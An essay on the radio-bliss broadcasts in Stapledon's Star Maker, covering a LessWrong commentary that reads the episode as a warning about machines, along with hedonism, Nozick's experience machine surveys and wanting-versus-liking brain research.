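Canavan describes most of the forces involved. He notes that the supporters of radio promise an end to war, that selfish nationalists corrupt it, and that the cause of the recurring collapses is unknown. He also writes, however, that a degradation of thought "spurred by mass media" drives the Other Men into a suicidal war. That is a fair account of the hate campaign but a much less fair one of the pleasure broadcasts, whose audience was demanding peace until the armourers intervened. His other explanation, a fundamental imbalance between individual and community, fits better, since Bvalltu describes the decline partly as a loss of the capacity for community.

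Canavan also says that civilization on the planet always collapses at a technological level like that of Earth's twentieth century. Bvalltu's belief that man has repeatedly reached about the same height and the fossil diagram give this some support, but the previous cycle's relics, with their nineteenth-century machinery, count against it. The difference affects the moral of the story, because radio would seem far more likely to have caused the collapses if every civilization had fallen soon after inventing it.

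Justin Bullock, a reader concerned with AI, has taken the episode as a warning about machines in general. On 31 December 2021 he posted an abridged version with a commentary on LessWrong, a forum that covers the risks of AI, among other topics. Bullock has a doctorate in public administration and policy analysis, and the post belongs to a series that is as much about large organizations as about computers. The series uses "hybrid superintelligences" to mean states and corporations that combine people with information technology and develop their own goals, which may not be good for the people inside them. Its introduction, *How Humanity Lost Control and Humans Lost Liberty* (2021), calls the Other Earth "An early cautionary tale". In the commentary, Bullock concludes that the Other Men's own inventions destroyed them, and that beyond some point mechanization may damage the human spirit.

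The abridgement makes this conclusion easier to reach than the full chapter does. It keeps the skull-cap, the slums, the broken strikes and the whole plan for life in bed, then goes straight to the rivalry between the empires. It leaves out the peace movement, the owners and their Other Fascism, the religious and military war party, and the armourers. It keeps Stapledon's sentence beginning "Trouble was successfully created" but omits the people who created the trouble. A reader of this version sees a population sink into broadcast pleasure and go to war a few paragraphs later, and will naturally suppose that the pleasure led to the war.

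Bullock later cuts part of Bvalltu's theory. He keeps Bvalltu's doubts about cosmic rays and his belief that some hidden consequence of man's own achievement undoes him each time. He omits the passage in which Bvalltu admits that he does not know what this consequence is and wonders whether the golden age itself started the decline. He also omits the opposing view that science could have saved the race if it had come sooner. After so many pages about machines, "achievement" seems to mean mechanization. Bullock's moral has some basis in the novel, since Bvalltu suspects that science has created conditions hostile to spiritual vigour. But Bvalltu only suspects this, and he thinks the trouble may have started when there were few or no machines.

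In a later instalment, *Revisiting Brave New World Revisited* (2022), Bullock groups the Other Earth with Huxley's novel because people in both give up liberty for comfort and entertainment, and contrasts both with the rule of fear in George Orwell's *1984*. The comparison with Huxley fits the bed-for-life scheme well, but not the Other Fascism or the weeks before the war. Bullock also quotes the journalist George Packer, who describes a new kind of present-day regime as "a blend of Orwell and Huxley, cruelty and entertainment". Packer was not writing about Stapledon, but his phrase suits the Other Earth better than the comparison with Huxley alone.

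The missing passages would also have helped Bullock's argument. When a reader asked what could be done, Bullock recommended moving power and property from large organizations and machine intelligences to as many people as possible. On the Other Earth, a few owners hold nearly all the land, factories and mines, and they create a fascist movement when it seems their workers might stop working.

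## Is a life of broadcast pleasure a bad life?

The Other Men never found out what universal radio-bliss was like, because the war began before anyone could put a whole population to bed. But they argued about it in advance, and Stapledon reports several objections, most of which have little to do with whether the person in bed has a good life.

If the religious opponents are right that the soul must prepare for eternity, a listener is wasting the time he has to prepare, but this objection depends on there being an afterlife. Stapledon's narrator does not count on one. On the hill in chapter I he asks whether the love in his marriage guarantees that he and his wife will live for ever, and decides that it guarantees only "its own imperfect rightness". In the preface, Stapledon reserves the word "spiritual" for the attempt to find an attitude that suits our experience as a whole. He calls this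 attempt a sham if it does not make people determined to serve humanity.

The nationalists would rather see their people fighting and ruling others. Stapledon understood the attraction. In *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (1929), he argued that many men fought in 1914 because religious faith was fading and the nation gave them something greater than themselves to serve. He thought the need was real but the nation was "a sorry substitute for the God of Love". The owners only need workers and offer no view of the good life.

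Every country also has a "small and bewildered party" that opposes both radio-bliss and its other critics. Its members believe that the goal of human activity is a worldwide community whose awakened and creative members would fulfil the potential of the human spirit. They take much of this from religious seers of the distant past and add some modern science. The scientists misunderstand the party, the clergy curse it, the militarists ridicule it, and the radio enthusiasts ignore it.

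This is very close to what Stapledon believed. His narrator values his marriage as a small example of the same thing, a "coolly critical, shrewdly ridiculing, but loving mutual contact", and the priests of Bvalltu's golden age campaigned for it. But the party has no visible programme and doesn't affect events. The party may be partly a self-portrait, since in the preface Stapledon counts himself among the intellectuals who are ineffective as direct supporters of the cause.

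### Drunkards and game-players

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ethical hedonism as the view that only pleasure has worth and only pain or displeasure has the opposite of worth. In 1929 Stapledon attacked a related but more elaborate theory by the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse, who had argued that the good is a harmony of satisfactions, in which each person's impulses conflict as little as possible with one another and with everyone else's. Radio-bliss seems to achieve this harmony fairly well, because someone enjoying a recorded banquet takes no food from anyone else.

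Stapledon asks the reader to imagine beings whose only impulse is to get gloriously drunk. A nourishing, intoxicating manna falls from the sky, nobody ever has a headache, and each drinker knows the others are equally happy. They live in complete harmony, yet he thinks we would judge their world less good than our own. A defender of Hobhouse might blame the monotony, so Stapledon imagines a second world where people have a great variety of impulses, all of them to play games. The games are so difficult that they occupy everyone's whole intelligence.

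The defender can still say that the players are missing love, art and science. Stapledon replies that we can suppose their capacities are as rich as ours, and their mental activities are of the same kinds and just as complex, but directed at different objects. If their world is still worse, the difference in objects must be the reason. The players delight in "phantasy" and ignore most of the universe.

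The bed-for-life scheme, which Stapledon published eight years later, is much like the drunkards' world with pipes instead of manna. The Authority's many alternative programmes would remove the monotony.

Stapledon suspects that pleasure is a response to value, or a sign of it, rather than what makes something valuable, because people who serve an ideal judge it to be good before they take pleasure in it. His own theory proposes that a thing is good when it fulfils a need or helps to fulfil one. By a need he means a tendency in a creature's nature, and the creature may never become conscious of it, so a person can be pleased without being fulfilled.

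The listening breed is a problem for this theory, because if the World Director of Broadcasting designs people whose whole nature is to lie still and listen, radio-bliss would apparently fulfil their needs. Stapledon could answer as he did about the game-players, that the world contains other tendencies which such people ignore. He writes that we are tempted to say "the universe itself" demands art, science, philosophy and the loving community. But he admits that it is very hard to find a logical ground for this conviction, and that we may only be indulging our own prejudices. A determined hedonist could accept both of his imaginary worlds and ask what is wrong with them.

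### What the listeners gain

The broadcasts offer the Other Men a great deal. They give a labourer pleasures he could never have paid for. The full scheme would also end drudgery, and its supporters want peace, whatever their motives. Although Stapledon does not mention it, a child with the bitter-sweet flavour would probably also have much less to fear from the neighbours, because people who spend their lives in separate beds would never taste one another.

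Most listeners would also be giving up a poor life, with a slum, a factory job and a likely world war, rather than life in a community of awakened persons. Stapledon had conceded in 1929 that "to those who lack pleasures, pleasure seems the end". He added that pleasure grows stale, but this is a prediction about human nature, and the broadcasters might prove it wrong by changing the programmes often enough.

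The bewildered party could reply that the slums should be cleared. They should be, and governments use the broadcasts to avoid clearing them, but this is a complaint about who controls the broadcasts. It would not apply to a free and reliable service that nobody could cut off and that any listener could leave at any time. Two other complaints would remain: that the pleasures are unreal, and that the listeners are passive and alone.

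### Nozick's machine

The standard modern test of the first complaint is the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time, and can draw on a large library that businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. Once inside, you don't know you are there. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

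Nozick gives three reasons for refusing the machine. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Finally, the machine confines us to a man-made world, where we have no contact with anything deeper than people can construct. In 1989 he added the case of a man who feels happy but whose admirers, wife and children are all pretending. Few parents would want that life for their child.

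Radio-bliss is easier to defend than the tank on some points and harder on others. The listener has picked the programme and presumably knows that it is one, so he is not deceived like the husband. He also receives a recording of a real event, since somebody did lie on that beach. Nozick's point about a man-made world therefore has less force, although the Broadcasting Authority decides which parts of the real world to record and leaves out everything unpleasant.

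The desire to do things counts more heavily against the broadcasts. Nozick's customer at least believes that he is writing the novel, whereas the listener knows that somebody else learned to dance, so he cannot be proud of the dancing. As for the desire to be a certain sort of person, the listener can show good taste in programmes, but he has no chance to be kind or brave.

Children who had never left their cots might know that they were receiving a programme about a beach but have little idea what a beach was.

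Nozick thought the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses", which would allow the factory hand his broadcast banquet after work.

### Why people refuse

Nozick expected most people to turn the machine down, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Their reasons were often irrelevant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused would not accept the terms of the scenario. Some worried that the machine would break down, and others said they had responsibilities to other people.

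Felipe De Brigard wondered whether people were simply attached to the lives they had. In a 2010 paper, he reversed the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door one Saturday morning and explains that, because of a mistake, your whole life so far has been a computer program. De Brigard asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy whether they would like to be unplugged, and told different groups different things about the real life waiting for them.

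| Real life outside the machine | Chose to return to it |
|---|---|
| No description | 54 per cent |
| Inmate of a maximum-security prison | 13 per cent |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

People who cared above all about reality should have left in every case, and people who cared only about pleasure should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many participants showed status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), also points to risk aversion.

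*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reports that each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent amounts to one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the experiment quotes only the 13 per cent, which makes the reversal look much more dramatic than it was. That figure comes from the prison version, where a bias is hardly needed to explain why someone would want to stay in the machine.

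Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all his best experiences happened there. About 55 per cent of the students thought that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But the machine offered him a far more enjoyable life, so someone who valued both reality and pleasure could have given the same answer as a hedonist.

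Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made Boris equally happy in both lives and put the question to 81 people online. This time 73, just over 90 per cent, chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the survey didn't offer the answer "the two lives are equally good", which a hedonist would choose. That was a serious omission. Still, hedonists who had to pick one of the two lives should have divided about evenly between them, and when Rowland asked people to explain their answers, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

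The results suggest that most people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure, or to escape enough misery. A slum-dweller on the Other Earth is more like De Brigard's prisoner than his millionaire, and might sensibly choose a lifetime in bed with broadcast pleasure even without believing that pleasure is all that matters.

The results also depend a good deal on what people are offered. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that doesn't alter a person's perception of the world, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that Nozick's machine offers far more than pleasure, since its users might pursue truth or beauty inside it. Participants widely rejected a machine that gave everyone pleasure and nothing else. Radio-bliss falls somewhere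 between Nozick's machine and this one, because it provides rich and varied sensations but the listener can't pursue anything.

### Company

Nozick found it distressing that in the machine you would be "alone in your particular illusion". He thought it would be less objectionable if everyone shared an illusion, but still objectionable. Weijers later tested how much the company of others matters. Of 140 Americans, 42 per cent said it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine with no real people in it. Another 101 considered a version in which all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In this group 68 per cent accepted. Apparently, many people value reality in large part because other people are there.

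Weijers's machine would at least have supplied improved copies of the missing relatives. The Broadcasting Authority supplies the embraces of strangers.

The Other Men are already lonely, and Stapledon writes that anyone who sees more than his own image in a neighbour's eyes is "outraged and terrified". A broadcast might do such people some good, because it lets them feel what somebody else feels.

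The narrator explores the planet in much the same way, by sharing his hosts' sensations. Stapledon does not point out the resemblance, but he can hardly have thought second-hand experience worthless when he built a novel on it. Bvalltu, however, knows the narrator is there. They question each other, Bvalltu keeps some thoughts private, and the two try to do rescue work together. A love-broadcaster never learns who is wearing the skull-cap, and the listener cannot speak to him or the woman.

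Making the service free and safe would not fix this. Listeners would still lack the two things Stapledon's idea of community requires, which are people who know them and work to share. A radio system that let people answer one another and do something together would meet much of the objection, so the problem is not radio itself. But that system would be a different invention, and the Other Men show no sign of wanting it.

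### Wanting and liking

They want the broadcasts passionately, which seems to be good evidence that they enjoy them, though experiments on real brains give some reason for caution. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats press a lever for a short burst of current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours, or about ten times a minute, and almost stopped when the current was off. Many people concluded that the experimenters had found a pleasure centre.

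The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that wanting a thing and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats make recognizable faces at tastes they like and dislike. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that brain stimulation could make rats eat eagerly without making them look as though they liked the food any better. A rat may therefore press a lever thousands of times without feeling much pleasure.

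More recent experiments can target particular cells. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) describes mice that pressed a lever to make a laser activate their dopamine neurons for five seconds. When the experimenters swapped the active lever with a dummy, the mice changed levers, and they showed no sign of having had enough. Researchers still use self-stimulation to study addiction. In *Assessment of Addictive Behavior in Rats with Partial Knockout* (2026), rats press a pedal for half a second of stimulation, and the experimenters measure how often they press and how weak the current can be before they stop pressing.

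In these experiments, the current or laser acted on parts of the animals' brains involved in reward, whereas Stapledon's device transmits a performer's whole experience, presumably including the enjoyment. The experiments therefore leave open whether his listeners would be joyless or unable to stop. But they do show that demand is weak evidence of happiness, and Stapledon's phrase "greed for radio-bliss" describes only demand.

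The difference between wanting and liking matters most to the claim that the service is voluntary. If the broadcasts stimulated wanting more than liking, a listener who was free to get up might enjoy the programmes less every year and still never leave. An adult could at least weigh that risk before going to bed, but the children in the cots could not, because the Authority would have designed them for listening and taught them nothing else. For the scheme to be voluntary, children would have to grow up outside it until they were old enough to choose, and some adults would have to stay out of bed to look after them.
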